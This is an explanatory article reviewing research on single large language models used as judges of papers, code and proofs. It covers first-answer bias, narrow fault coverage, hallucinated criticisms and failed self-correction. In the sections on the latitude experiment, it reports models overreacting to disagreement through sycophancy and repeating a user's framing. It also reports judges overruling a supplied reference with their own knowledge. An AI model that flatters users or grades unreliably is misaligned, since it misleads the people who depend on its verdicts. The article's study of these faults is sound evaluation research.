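# When one language model judges technical work: attachment to its first answer, narrow coverage and hallucination

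## What does it mean for one model to judge technical work, and how is failure measured?

An LLM judge is a large language model used to assess a piece of work, such as a research paper, a computer program or a mathematical proof. A large language model is a program that generates text from patterns it has learned in a very large body of writing. The judge receives the work with instructions about what to look for, and returns a verdict ("correct", "reject"), a score, or a written list of criticisms. An LLM judge that writes criticisms of research papers is called an AI reviewer. AI reviewers are already used on a large scale. The AAAI-26 conference ran them on all 22,977 submissions to its main track (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*). *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) examines models that decide whether a program meets its stated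 requirements and give their reasons.

Often a single model does all the judging and gives one assessment. Critics say the model sticks to its first answer, covers only some of what matters, and makes false claims. These criticisms are plausible but too vague to test until someone defines what to count.

### What goes in and what comes out

In the simplest set-up, the judge grades one item at a time. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to rate news summaries this way. The prompt described the task and a criterion, such as coherence on a scale of 1 to 5. The model wrote its own evaluation steps and then gave a score. Because models tend to return the same whole number repeatedly, *G-EVAL* averaged the possible scores, weighting each by its probability. For example, a judge that puts half its probability on 3 and half on 4 gives 3.5.

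Alternatively, the judge sees two items and picks the better one or declares a tie. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) expected absolute scores to fluctuate more than comparisons when the judge model changes. But a comparison does not show whether the winner is good, since two proofs can both be wrong, so technical review mostly means grading one item.

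A judge's accuracy also depends on whether it has a reference answer, meaning a known correct answer to compare the work with. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ten mathematics questions, showing it each pair of candidate answers in both orders. With the default prompt, it passed a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. Adding a reference solution to the prompt reduced this to 3 of 20. GPT-4 could solve at least some of these problems when asked separately, but it was misled by the candidate answers. *JudgeBench* (2024) tested a prompt that has the judge write its own reference answer first, which helps only to the extent that this answer is right. A new research paper usually has no reference answer.

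The AI reviewers that Kim and colleagues studied show how much a single judge can now do. Each was one model with access to the manuscript, supplementary files, code, a command line and web search. It could raise at most five criticisms per paper, each with evidence. For one paper on simulating molecules, an AI reviewer objected that a central matrix calculation could fail as the training data grew. It quoted the manuscript, the line of code that passes the matrix to a solver without checking it, and a warning from the solver's documentation.

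This still counts as single-agent evaluation because one model does one line of work, with or without tools, and no second model checks it. In multi-agent evaluation, several model instances vote, debate or take separate parts of the task. The usual argument for a panel, as Yu (2025) puts it in the review *When AIs Judge AIs*, is that a lone judge may have its own biases and offers only one perspective. A "second opinion" could mean any of the three kinds of review that Song (2026) distinguishes in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, which are review inside the session that produced the work, review by the same model in a fresh session, and review by a different model. A fresh session removes the earlier conversation but still uses the same trained model.

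### Where the charges come from

LLM judging spread from 2023, when Zheng and colleagues popularised the name "LLM-as-a-judge". They reported that GPT-4 agreed with people about which of two chatbot replies was better more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Liu and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.514 between GPT-4's scores and human ratings of news summaries, the best of any automatic method they compared. Neither figure measures how well a model judges technical work.

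*Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023) proposed letting models argue with one another. It claimed that a lone model, once confident in an answer, cannot produce new thoughts by reflecting on it, even when the answer is wrong. Its experiments used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the small open model Vicuna on ambiguous translations and trick arithmetic.

These papers are starting points. Their numbers describe models several generations old and shouldn't be assumed to hold for other uses. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) complain in *LLJ Cards* that people often treat a judge as permanently validated by an earlier study, when its scores can only be valid for a particular use. For example, a model's agreement with the public about chatbot replies is no evidence that it can find the gap in a proof.

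### Measuring attachment to a first answer

First-answer bias is a model's tendency to keep its initial answer more often than the evidence warrants because it has already given that answer. Showing this bias requires a comparison in which only the visibility of the earlier answer changes. Persistence alone is not enough, since a model should keep a correct answer.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model sticks to its first answer because that answer is displayed to it. The model first answers a two-way question about the latitude of a city. A second prompt then gives it advice from a fictitious second model, along with that adviser's stated accuracy, and asks for a final answer. In some runs this prompt displays the model's first answer, and in others it replaces that answer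 with "xx". The displayed answer adds no information about the city, so if the model changes its answer less often in those runs, the display is responsible. Nobody can run this test on people, because they remember what they said. Another condition hides the first answer and gives no advice, to measure how often the answer changes merely through random sampling and the model's sensitivity to small changes in the prompt.

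The words "than the evidence warrants" need a standard too, and the team took theirs from Bayes' rule. Suppose a model puts 80% on option B, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time says A. The probability of B should then fall to

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 63%.

The model has moved too little if it stays at 80% and too much if it drops to 40%. The same design can be used for a proof or a program. Researchers can show the judge its earlier verdict in one run, hide it in another, and compare the results. The size of the effect may differ, because a judge can reread the proof, while a model asked for a latitude has to rely on memory.

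### The trouble with "confirmation bias"

Much of the literature calls this behaviour confirmation bias, a term from psychology for seeking, interpreting or weighing evidence in favour of what one already believes. Kumaran and colleagues use the term alongside the more precise "choice-supportive bias". Confirmation bias is also used to describe at least two other things.

*Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (Kim and Torr, 2025) uses "confirmation bias" to mean a model's tendency to favor answers that fit the prompt's framing. For example, a model asked which health risks of the food additive MSG science has proven tends to list alleged harms instead of reporting the scientific consensus that MSG is safe. The model is confirming the user's belief, and may not have given an earlier answer of its own.

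Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, use the term differently, to mean testing only the cases that fit one's current hypothesis. They adapted a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, who told people that the numbers 2-4-6 obey a hidden rule and let them try other triples. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" and tries 8-10-12 hears "yes" and learns little. Trying 1-2-3 would also get a "yes", but it would disprove the guess, because the rule is any increasing sequence. They measure the ratio of tests that don't fit the current guess to tests that do. A low ratio is not always a bias, because if the true rule is narrower than the guess, a test that fits the guess can refute it.

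Other papers use the term even more broadly. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) take a model's accuracy on facts that support its current conclusion, subtract its accuracy on new facts that defeat that conclusion, and call a positive difference confirmation bias. *CogBias* (2026) uses one category for both sticking to the model's own output and agreeing with the user.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If a judge wrongly passes a proof because it is sticking to an earlier verdict, hiding that verdict may help. If the prompt asked it to explain why the proof works, the prompt should be rewritten. If it checked the lemma only on cases where the lemma holds, it needs an instruction to look for counterexamples. Jhaveri and colleagues found that instructions of this kind raised the average rate of rule discovery from 42% to 56% in the six models they ran in a mode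 that reasons at length before answering. That is encouraging, but it is not evidence about the other two problems.

### Measuring what the judge misses and what it makes up

Coverage is the share of a known set of faults or concerns that a reviewer raises. The hard part is establishing that set. Song planted five errors in each of 30 items (code modules, tutorials and presentation scripts), 150 in all, and used a program to match the reviewer's findings to them by location and keywords. Kim and colleagues took the criticisms that human reviewers had made of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals and measured how many of them an AI reviewer also made. The number of planted errors is known exactly, but they may not resemble the mistakes that authors really make. Human reviewers' criticisms come from real reviews, but they cannot be assumed to include every fault.

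The matching rule also matters. If one reviewer says a figure lacks error bars and another says its colours are hard to read, they address the same target but make different criticisms. In Kim and colleagues' data, a second human reviewer addressed the same target for 43.8% of the first reviewer's points, but made the same criticism for only 25.8%. Overlap, how often two reviewers raise the same criticism of the same part of the work, depends on the matching rule in the same way.

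A hallucination is a statement by the judge that is false, or that the work and its sources do not support. The hallucination rate is the share of checked statements that are hallucinations, and checking them takes a lot of time. Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms, human and AI, partly on whether each one was correct, meaning that the problem existed in the paper and the reviewer had stated it clearly. When two scientists rated the same criticism for correctness, they agreed 85.8% of the time. Some of that agreement would be expected by chance, since most criticisms were correct. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, one standard statistic that allows for chance gives 0.28 and another gives 0.82, so small differences between reviewers on this measure are not very reliable.

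The false-alarm share, a simpler measure related to the hallucination rate, is the proportion of the faults a reviewer raises that are not real. It misses some hallucinations, such as an invented quotation used to support a real fault.

Suppose a paper has 10 real faults and a judge reports 8 faults, 5 of them real. Its coverage is 5 out of 10, or 50%, and its false-alarm share is 3 out of 8, or 37.5%. A second judge reports 20 faults and catches 8 of the real ones, while a third reports only 2, both real.

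| Judge | Faults raised | Of these, real | Coverage | False-alarm share | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 5 | 50% | 37.5% | 56% |
| Talkative | 20 | 8 | 80% | 60% | 53% |
| Cautious | 2 | 2 | 20% | 0% | 33% |

The talkative judge has better coverage than the original but more false alarms, while the cautious judge has worse coverage and fewer false alarms. Neither figure therefore means much alone. Song, like many researchers, reports F1, which combines the two (twice the number of real faults found, divided by the number of faults raised plus the number that exist). The original and talkative judges have almost the same F1, though an author would find them very different to deal with.

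Instructions alone can change these numbers. Kim and colleagues set a limit of five criticisms, so no judge could exceed 50% coverage of this paper. In planted-error tests, a finding that matches no planted error counts against the reviewer, even though it may be a real fault.

### Why the numbers need a human beside them

Whether a coverage of 50% is poor or a false-alarm share of 10% is tolerable depends on the baseline. The obvious baseline is the human verdict, which is not very reliable.

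In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, one committee accepted 43 and the other 44, and only 22 papers were on both lists (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). When the conference repeated the exercise in 2021 with 882 papers, the committees disagreed on 203, or 23.0% (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). This rate is modest only because both committees rejected most papers. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. Committees deciding at random, at the same acceptance rate, would have disagreed on 35.1% of all papers.

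An LLM judge that departed from a committee's decision on 23% of papers would therefore do as well, by this measure, as a second committee of experts. Even perfect agreement would not prove the judge right. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that chose papers by counting references would agree and still be wrong. They also found no correlation between reviewers' scores and later citations among the papers accepted in 2014, although scores were somewhat related to citations among the rejected ones.

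Kim and colleagues conclude that matching human verdicts is a weak test, and that one should compare individual criticisms instead. That seems right, and comparing criticisms also gives a baseline for false alarms. The scientists judged 92.3% of the criticisms by each paper's best-rated human reviewer to be correct, and 79.1% of those by the worst-rated, so between about one in thirteen and one in five of the human reviewers' points were wrong or unclear.

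## Why does a model stick to its first answer?

A judge that accepts the same faulty proof twice may be sticking to its first verdict, or it may have misread the same lemma both times.

### What a visible answer does

Kumaran and colleagues designed their latitude experiment to separate these cases. They mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google that got about three quarters of the questions right. It answered 2,000 questions, then decided again on each one under 36 conditions. The conditions varied whether the model could see its first answer, whether the advice it received agreed, disagreed or was blank, and how accurate the adviser was said to be (six levels from 50% to 100%). Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was shown. These figures come from the version of the study released in July 2025; a journal version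 followed in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026.

The two sets of runs differ only in whether the model can see its first answer, so this accounts for the 19-point gap. The contrast was sharpest when the advice was blank, where Gemma never changed an answer it could see. OpenAI's GPT-4o, given harder questions, changed 0.7% of visible answers and 35.2% of hidden ones.

Seeing its own answer also raised Gemma's confidence, adding about 0.21 to the probability of that answer. The team measured confidence from the probabilities Gemma assigned to options "a" and "b", rescaled to match how often it was right. When Gemma saw neither its answer nor any advice, its confidence stayed almost exactly where it should have been, so asking twice did not in itself distort it.

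Gemma was evidently reading the question rather than just copying its earlier answer. The team tested this with a task that Gemma always gets right, picking the even number out of two, and displayed the wrong number as if Gemma had chosen it. Gemma changed the answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when the display showed its real answer. It still kept the obvious mistake in about a quarter of cases, averaged over all kinds of advice.

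Another possibility is that text in the prompt outweighs knowledge stored in the model. To test this, the team put 400 invented cities and their latitudes in the prompt, so that all the relevant information was there. The bias was about as large as before, with the model changing 33.2% of its answers when they were hidden and 17.2% when they were visible.

The bias disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to another model of similar size. Gemma then changed 31.3% of hidden answers and 33.2% of visible ones, no real difference. The team concludes that the model favours consistency with itself and is not simply anchored to any answer it sees. This is the natural reading, but the new prompt also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, so it changed how reliable the answer seemed as well as whose it was.

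### Stubborn and easily swayed

Gemma overreacted to disagreement, which is surprising for a model that sticks to its first answer. When that answer was hidden, opposing advice lowered Gemma's confidence by an average of 2.58 times the correct amount. In the earlier Bayes example, an adviser with 70% accuracy who says A should lower an 80% confidence in B by only 17 points, to 63%. A drop 2.58 times as large would take the model to about 37%, and it would switch to A even though B was still more likely.

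That calculation applies an average to a single case, but Gemma's choices fit it. A Bayesian choosing between two options switches only when the adviser's accuracy exceeds its own confidence. When the first answer was hidden and the adviser was 70% accurate, Gemma switched more often than not unless its confidence was above about 96%. Even when the adviser was 50% accurate, which the prompt described as random chance, Gemma usually switched if its confidence was below 77%. Advice that agreed with Gemma had about the right effect, at 1.10 times the Bayesian change.

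The two errors shift confidence in opposite directions. After opposing advice, Gemma's confidence in its first answer was on average 0.30 too low when that answer was hidden and 0.09 too high when it was visible. A judge could therefore look reasonably balanced because one bias is masking the other.

| Model | Reduction in answer changes when the first answer is visible | Switches after opposing advice, answer hidden | Switches after opposing advice, answer visible | Reaction to opposing advice (Bayes = 1) |
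|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.4 points | 85.0% | 39.2% | 2.58 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.7 points | 73.8% | 39.2% | 3.40 |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 points | 87.9% | 83.8% | 2.44 |
| o1-preview | 24.5 points | 81.8% | 36.2% | no data |

All four models show first-answer bias, including o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. (OpenAI does not give users the probabilities needed for the last column.) The balance between the two errors varies widely among them. For GPT-4o, seeing its first answer hardly reduced how much a disagreeing adviser swayed it.

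Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the overreaction comes from training on human preferences, which can teach models sycophancy, the tendency to defer to whoever they are talking to. They add that sycophancy can't be the whole explanation, because a sycophantic model should also give too much weight to agreement, and Gemma gave supporting advice no special weight. For the same reason, they don't call their result confirmation bias. They could test the effect of supporting advice properly only when the first answer was hidden, because when it was visible, confidence was usually above 90% already and had little room to rise.

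Disagreement does not always have this effect. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), models became more confident during a debate despite seeing the other side's arguments. Those models had a side to defend and wrote out their own case, while Gemma saw one letter and an accuracy figure. A judge's response to an objection may depend heavily on which of these situations its task resembles.

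### How earlier words shape later ones

A language model writes a small piece of text at a time, choosing each piece based on all the text so far, including its own earlier output. Once a review contains "The proof is correct", the most likely continuation is a list of reasons why the proof is correct. Those reasons can read like an independent check even though they only justify the opening sentence.

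The researcher Steven Lehr gives this kind of explanation in Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025), discussing an experiment on a GPT model's attitude to Vladimir Putin. Favourable text about Putin in the model's context should make later text more favourable. Lehr adds that this doesn't explain the much larger effects that appeared when the model was given a sense of agency. Similarly, in the latitude experiment, the bias disappeared when the prompt credited the same visible answer to another model. An answer's stated origin therefore seems to matter as well as the answer itself.

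An obvious precaution is to make the judge reason first and give its verdict last. This technique, known as chain-of-thought prompting, keeps the verdict off the page while the model is reasoning. But the model may lean towards an answer before it writes anything. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, examined this by splitting the process into two steps. If Q is the question, R the written reasoning (the rationale) and A the answer, then

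P(A, R | Q) = P(R | Q) × P(A | Q, R).

The first factor on the right is the chance that the model produces a particular rationale. The second is the chance that it gives a particular answer after reading that rationale. A prior leaning towards one answer can distort either factor.

The study measured each model's initial leaning toward an answer by recording the probability it gave to every option of a multiple-choice question when it had to answer immediately. If nearly all the probability fell on one option, the leaning counted as strong. The study then let the model reason and compared the results. It tested three small open models, Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and OLMo2-7B.

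Most of the detailed analysis concerns Mistral-7B on common-sense questions. When the model leaned strongly towards one option at the start, its rationales were shorter, with a larger share explaining that option and a smaller share explaining why the others were wrong. The rationale was also more likely to end up supporting the immediate answer. These patterns are not necessarily a fault, because a model that finds a question easy should be brief and keep its answer. It is more worrying that reasoning also seldom corrected Mistral when it was confidently wrong at the start.

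In the second step, the researchers gave one model a rationale written by another. They chose cases where the rationale contained enough to answer the question but supported a different option from the one the reading model had favoured. On the common-sense questions, OLMo2-7B followed Mistral's rationale 78% of the time when its own leaning was weak and 50% when it was strong. This shows that a prior leaning can override a written argument. The model may still have been right to resist, because the test measured only whether it followed the rationale, not whether the rationale was correct.

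The effect of reasoning varied by task. It raised Mistral's accuracy on algebra word problems from 21.7% to 34.3%, but lowered it slightly on the common-sense questions, from 71.1% to 69.0%. On a set of yes-or-no questions that require background facts, reasoning added 3.5 points for Mistral, and 7.4 points when the prompt supplied the facts. Llama3-8B showed a similar pattern, but OLMo2-7B gained slightly less with the facts than without them. Wan and colleagues infer that prior leanings do the most damage when the model has to fill in knowledge from memory. If so, a judge that is given the data and code should do better than one that relies on what it remembers about the field.

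These leanings exist before the model has given any answer, so hiding an earlier verdict would not remove them. This makes them a different problem from the one in the latitude experiment.

### Do models look for evidence against themselves?

A judge could correct a mistaken first impression by looking for a counterexample. Jhaveri and colleagues measured how often models do this in their number-rule game, where each round a model guesses the rule and tests three numbers. They ran eleven model set-ups through 80 games each, with up to 45 rounds per game. In all eleven, most tests fitted the current guess. Models that tested more sets of numbers that broke their guess also tended to discover more rules.

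Longer reasoning improved the results without producing more of these tests. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B found the hidden rule in 33% of games in its ordinary mode and in 41% in its "thinking" mode, where it writes a long chain of reasoning first. Yet the share of its tests that could contradict its guess fell from about one in three to one in eight. The two smaller Qwen3 models showed the same pattern. The thinking version of Qwen3-32B did run more of these tests when the prompt told it to construct a triple opposite in some respect to the previous one. About one in three of its tests could then contradict its guess, and it found the rule in 61% of games.

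The habit can also carry over to mathematics. The team trained Qwen3-8B on records of its own play under the "opposites" instruction, then gave it problems from the 2025 AIME, a hard American school competition. After each wrong answer, they told the model it was wrong and let it try again, up to five times. The trained version eventually solved 60% of the problems, compared with 33% for the original. The 32-billion-parameter version improved from 73% to 80%, a gain small enough to be chance. These results are good evidence that training can make a model more willing to abandon a failed approach, but weaker evidence about judging, because nobody tells a lone judge that its verdict is wrong.

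DERELAB, an August 2026 benchmark by Sadhu and colleagues, tests whether models revise a conclusion when they are given evidence against it. Each model gets general rules about objects with nonsense names, so it can't rely on memory, and then receives facts one at a time. After each fact, the model says whether a certain conclusion still holds. In 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type, models were significantly more accurate on facts that supported their current "yes" than on facts that should have overturned it.

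Some of the gaps are very large. On problems in which general rules have exceptions, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 correctly abandoned its "yes" only 3.5% of the time. Attachment may not be the only cause, since a model that always said "yes" would be right whenever a new fact supported that answer and wrong whenever one overturned it. The earlier answers also stayed in the conversation throughout, so the experiment cannot show how much seeing them contributed.

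Another result suggests that models often recognise evidence against a conclusion but still answer wrongly. After each fact in the problems with exceptions, the researchers asked the model whether it strengthened or weakened the conclusion. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95.4% of the overturning facts as weakening, but gave the right answer on only 20.3% of them. A judge with the same fault could describe a serious flaw in a proof and still pass it, so the criticisms in a review may be more useful than its verdict.

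Extended thinking shrank Qwen3-32B's gap on the same type of problem from 67 percentage points to less than one. But GPT-5-mini is also a reasoning model, and its gap on those problems was 67 points. It had practically no gap on the benchmark's other type of problem, which concerns properties inherited through a hierarchy of categories. These were the only two set-ups in the study that reasoned at length, which is too few to say when thinking helps.

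### Can a lone model correct itself?

The 2023 paper *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* gave an often-repeated explanation, that once a model is confident in its answer, it cannot come up with new ideas by reflecting on it. The paper called this problem "degeneration of thought". One of its examples asks how many times a circle turns as it rolls around another circle with three times its radius. The right answer is four, because the distance accounts for three turns and going around the circle adds one. The model answered three, and when it reflected, it said it had used the correct formula.

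To measure the effect, the researchers had models reflect for five rounds and found that each round rarely disagreed with the one before. On 200 trick arithmetic questions, reflection raised GPT-3.5's accuracy only from 26.0% to 27.5%, whereas a debate between copies of the model reached 37.0%.

These figures don't establish that the first answer caused the model's poor performance. The paper also tested a majority vote over several separately sampled answers, which reached only 29.5% even though the model produced each answer without seeing an earlier one. GPT-3.5 seems mostly to have been misled by the same tricks each time. "Cannot" is also too strong, because reflection improved some of the translations in the same paper. Human raters' average score for translations of sentences with ambiguous words rose from 3.14 to 3.43 out of 5.

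The later experiments support the narrower claim that a model very rarely changes its answer when it sees that answer again and receives no new information. Gemma and GPT-4o behaved this way in the latitude task, although the prompt only allowed them to change their answers and did not ask for a careful check. When someone disagrees, the same models often change their answers, and do so too readily. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still repeats the idea of degeneration of thought, but makes the milder and more defensible claim that reflection "can" reinforce confidence in a wrong direction.

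Other work from 2023 found nearly the opposite problem. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) reported that models could not improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside feedback. Their scores fell on every benchmark, according to the summary in *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024), so the models must have been changing correct answers to wrong ones. *Are You Sure?* (2023) likewise found that performance dropped when a user challenged a model's answer.

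The arithmetic makes self-correction harder than it sounds. Suppose a model's first answers are right with probability *a*. On review it spoils a share *s* of the right answers and repairs a share *r* of the wrong ones. Its accuracy improves only if

(1 − *a*) × *r* > *a* × *s*.

Suppose a judge gets 80 out of 100 verdicts right. If it then changes 5% of those to wrong ones, it loses four, so it must correct more than a fifth of its 20 wrong verdicts to improve overall. The more accurate the judge, the more selective its changes have to be. A general instruction to change its answers more readily could therefore make a good judge worse.

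For this reason, newer research counts the answers that revision corrects separately from those it spoils. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes several such analyses, along with systems trained to correct themselves. One of these systems, SCoRe (2025), uses reinforcement learning over several rounds of answering, rewarding the model for good results as it practises. The 2023 finding was about models without that training, so it isn't a permanent limit on what a single model can do.

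But more reflection doesn't always help. In *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026), small models that wrote longer reasoning while correcting themselves tended to be less accurate. Hard questions may cause both the longer reasoning and the errors, so this doesn't prove that shorter reasoning would help.

The prompt can also make revision more selective. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) used a critic prompt that presents the first answer as a "proposed answer" and tells the model not to assume the answer is right or wrong. The critic may report an error only if it can identify a specific mistake, and it must not write a new answer. This wording addresses both faults in the latitude experiment because it doesn't tell the model that the answer is its own and it requires a reason before anything changes.

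Outside feedback is even more dependable when it is available. The 2023 paper on self-correction cites models that fixed their code after seeing the results of running it, and others that checked answers with search engines and calculators. A failed test gives the model new evidence, which it may not get from reviewing its own answer.

### From trivia to technical review

Nearly all of these experiments use trivia, common-sense questions or logic puzzles with short answers, and many of the models are small or several generations old. A judge of technical work can reread what it is judging, which may make it less attached to its first verdict. But that verdict may also come with a page of justification, which gives the judge more text to stay consistent with. None of these studies shows which effect is stronger.

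Some evidence suggests that the pattern extends beyond trivia questions. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a statistical model to Gemma's behaviour on four-option trivia questions, and it also closely predicted how Gemma responded to visible answers and advice on school mathematics problems. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, by Zhuang, Cao and colleagues, used tasks closer to judging, adapted from studies of memory and evaluation in people. Across 19 models, it found that a model acting as an evaluator may favour the options it chose at first.

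That matters for technical review because a judge can often see an answer of its own, such as the score it gave in an earlier round or the solution it worked out before reading the one it has to grade.

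## Does the judge mark work against its own answer?

A judge that solves a problem before grading someone else's solution can compare that solution with its own answer. Some prompts require the judge to solve the problem first, as in *JudgeBench*, and one in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also tells it to make the comparison. A judge can also do this without being told to. For example, a model that has learned one value for a compound's melting point may mark down a paper that reports another, even if it never writes down its own value.

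If its own answer is wrong, the judge blames the author for a mistake it made itself.

### The four cases

The likely error depends on whether the judge's answer is right and whether the work is.

| | The work is right | The work is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's answer is right | The answers agree and the judge should pass the work. It may still fail a right answer in an unfamiliar form. | The answers differ and the judge should fail the work. It may still pass it if the argument is persuasive enough to make it drop its own answer. |
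| The judge's answer is wrong | The answers differ, so the judge is likely to fail correct work. | If both contain the same mistake, the judge is likely to pass the work. If the mistakes differ, it will probably fail the work, but for the wrong reason. |

For a judge that does nothing but compare final answers, the overall accuracy is easy to work out. Let *a* be the share of questions that the judge answers correctly. On the questions it gets wrong, let *w* be the share of the work that is right, and *c* the chance that wrong work contains the same mistake as the judge's answer. Then

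accuracy = *a* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *w*) × (1 − *c*).

The second part of the sum is the wrong work that the judge fails because its own wrong answer is different. If *w* is 50% and *c* is 30%, a judge that answers 80% of the questions correctly grades 87% of the work correctly, and one that answers 40% correctly grades 61% correctly. Both judges fail all correct work on the questions they get wrong. This is especially dangerous when reviewing research, because a paper that correctly overturns an accepted result will contradict a judge that learned that result.

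### Does knowing the answer make a better judge?

Real judges compare answers less mechanically than this. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested how closely a model's grading depends on its own ability to answer. Eleven models, including Llama 3.1 405B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large 2, judged answers written by three weaker models on 21 tasks that ranged from school arithmetic to creative writing. Each judge also answered the same questions in a separate run, so the researchers could sort its verdicts by whether its own answer was correct.

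On MMLU Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, the judges had F1 scores of 86% to 91% on questions they had answered correctly themselves, but only 33% to 55% on questions they had answered wrongly.

But much of this gap may have little to do with knowledge. The weaker models probably also struggle with the questions the judge gets wrong, so fewer of the answers to those questions are right, and F1 here rises when a judge passes right answers. If 80% of the answers to the easy questions and 20% of the answers to the hard ones were right, a judge that knew nothing and passed every answer would have an F1 of 89% on the easy questions and 33% on the hard ones, about the same gap as the real judges show.

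The real judges were more discriminating than that, but they also called too many answers correct. On average across the three main datasets, the share they called correct exceeded the true share by about 11 to 22 percentage points, depending on the judge. Judges often passed a wrong answer even when they had answered the question correctly themselves, as GPT-4 had done in the 2023 mathematics tests by Zheng and colleagues. In MMLU Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 rejected only around 60% of the wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly.

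To separate knowledge from this habit, Lin and colleagues used a partial correlation, which measures how closely two things go together once a third is held fixed. For each question, *G* is 1 if the judge answered it correctly and 0 if not. *J* is 1 if the judge graded the work correctly, and *A* is 1 if the work was right. Writing *r* for the ordinary correlation between two of these, the partial correlation of *G* and *J* is

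(*r*<sub>GJ</sub> − *r*<sub>GA</sub> × *r*<sub>JA</sub>) / √((1 − *r*<sub>GA</sub>²) × (1 − *r*<sub>JA</sub>²)).

Suppose the correlation between answering and grading is 0.5, which looks substantial. If *r*<sub>GA</sub> is also 0.5, because easy questions are easy for everyone, and *r*<sub>JA</sub> is 0.6, because the judge marks most answers "correct", the partial correlation is only 0.2 / 0.69, or about 0.29.

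The actual figures were about that low. Of the 33 combinations of judge and main dataset, 25 had correlations below 0.3 and none had one above 0.5. The arithmetic results mean little because the best judges missed hardly any of those questions, but the 1,400 questions from MMLU Pro gave correlations between 0.13 and 0.29. The judges could answer many questions correctly but failed to use those answers when grading.

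The standard prompt already told each judge to solve the question first. Lin and colleagues then also gave the judge its own earlier answer, labelled as the reference answer. The partial correlations rose to between 0.41 and 0.59 on MMLU Pro, and by about 0.35 on average across all 33 combinations. Telling a judge to solve the problem first evidently has a weaker effect than giving it its own solution as the reference.

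Tying a judge's grading more closely to its knowledge helps only if that knowledge is correct. On MMLU Pro, the new prompt improved grading by judges that answered more than about half of the questions correctly, but didn't help those below that level. The team expects the threshold to vary between datasets. They also warn that a judge may penalise a correct answer because it doesn't match its own wrong one, which is the lower-left case in the table. They didn't measure how often this happened, but it would explain why the prompt didn't help the weaker judges.

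### When the reference contradicts the judge

If a judge can use its own answer as an unwritten standard, that answer should interfere with grading against a written reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the reference answers in four sets of factual questions with false ones. The prompt told the judge to grade by the reference, so the judge should have passed an answer that matched the false reference and failed the true answer. In "random" swaps, the false reference was another answer of the same type from the same dataset. For example, a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* had the reference "Bing Russell" instead of "Shere Khan". In "plausible" swaps, GPT-5 wrote a believable false answer.

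On SciQ, a set of science questions, random swaps reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 98.5% to 49.8%, but GPT-5's only from 97.6% to 95.3%. These averages combine two kinds of verdict, which show different failures.

| Judge (SciQ, random swaps) | Passed answers that matched the false reference | Failed the true answers, as the reference required | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 85.5% | 49.8% |
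| Qwen-2.5-72B | 47.1% | 23.1% | 35.1% |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 91.8% | 95.3% |

GPT-4o's 49.8% comes from failing nearly every answer, not from guessing. If it had graded only from its own knowledge, it would have passed the true answers. It seems to have passed an answer only when both the reference and its own knowledge supported that answer. Qwen-2.5-72B came closer to ignoring the reference, since it seldom failed a true answer.

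Lee and colleagues attribute this to the judges' reliance on stored knowledge. Their best evidence is that the accuracy gap almost vanished when they used the judge's own wrong answer as the false reference. The judges could evidently follow the instructions as long as the reference didn't contradict their stored knowledge. Part of the improvement may be because these references were more plausible than random ones. But GPT-4o still lost 13 points on the same dataset when the false references were plausible and contradicted its stored knowledge, so plausibility doesn't explain all of the improvement. The effect was also stronger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly, which are probably less firmly fixed in a model's stored knowledge.

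Explicitly telling GPT-4o to use only the reference helped only somewhat, reducing its loss on SciQ from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking it to reason before its verdict increased the loss to 66.2. The team read 50 cases with random swaps in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. In all 50, the model's reasoning used its own knowledge to overrule the reference. For plausible swaps, reasoning reduced the loss slightly.

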